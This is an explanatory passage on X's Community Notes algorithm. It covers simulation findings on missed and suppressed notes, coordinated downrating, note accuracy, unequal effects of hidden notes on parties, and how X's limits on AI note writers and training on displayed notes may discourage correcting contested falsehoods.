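Researchers cannot observe how helpful a real note is, so Truong and colleagues simulated 20,000 notes of known helpfulness and ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. Even when all the raters were honest and neither side was polarised, the algorithm failed to display 30–40% of the notes it should have. In a smaller test where every simulated rater rated every note, it missed only about 1%, so the shortage of ratings is a large part of the problem.

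The algorithm missed more of the helpful notes when honest raters varied greatly in leniency or mostly rated notes from their own side. When the notes were highly polarised, most of those it displayed were not truly helpful. Truong and colleagues also found that a fairly small group of raters acting together could suppress helpful notes with a particular slant without affecting other notes. Notes with different slants would then be treated unequally, even though the algorithm applied the same formula to every note.

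The simulated raters follow the algorithm's own assumptions, and X has added safeguards over time, so the exact error rates may not apply to the live system. But coordinated rating does happen. The Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note earned "helpful" status within about three hours, then lost it roughly a day after the person who had made the claim asked a large group of followers to rate the note down. The timing suggests the appeal worked but does not prove it.

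Very active raters can have a disproportionate influence without coordinating. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) examines this by recalculating which notes would appear under different mixes of raters, using about 18 million ratings of notes on posts by Republicans and Democrats. A model trained on these ratings would learn from both political sides, but disproportionately from the people who rate most.

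### Accuracy and silence

There is good evidence that Community Notes are usually accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, a politically divisive subject, to be entirely accurate. In the pilot, professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading, and for 86% of them, at least one fact-checker agreed. Agreement from only one fact-checker is a weak test, but the larger field sample that Martel and colleagues used gave a similar result.

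The bridging rule gives some reason to expect this accuracy, because when a false note favors one side, the other will usually object to it. But the rule also blocks true notes that one side rejects, because notes with the same ratings are treated the same whether they are true or false. In the running example, the note saying "true" scored 0.35 and would stay hidden even if it were accurate.

Hidden notes are common. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that only 8.3% of notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025 reached "helpful" status, and a study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them. Many notes stay hidden because too few people have rated them, not only because of partisan disagreement. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes still awaiting a decision have fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% have enough ratings but lack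 the necessary agreement.

When raters disagree, showing no note avoids a false verdict and misleads fewer people than guessing would, but it can still affect the parties unequally. Suppose parties A and B each post 100 falsehoods, and someone writes an accurate note for each one. Supporters of each party accept every note on the other party's posts, but A's supporters accept 60 of the notes on their own party's posts and B's accept only 30. The system then displays 60 notes on A's posts and 30 on B's, leaving 40 of A's falsehoods and 70 of B's uncorrected. Every displayed note is correct, but B looks more truthful because its supporters reject more corrections.

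X's rules for AI writers may make this silence more common on contested questions. A writer's daily note limit depends on its success rate, the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A success rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The Community Writer also uses a model to predict which posts will get a successful note, and this filter skips 83% of posts in the broadest feed. The limit and the filter save volunteers' time and keep out poor notes, but they also discourage AI writers from correcting a falsehood that one party firmly believes, since even an accurate note is unlikely to succeed.

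The same selection affects training data. Displayed notes may be among the most reliable labels that ordinary people produce, but they mostly concern claims on which raters from both sides could agree. A training set made only of these notes would contain few examples of well-supported facts that one party rejects. If training also counted hidden notes as failures, the model would learn to avoid stating those facts.
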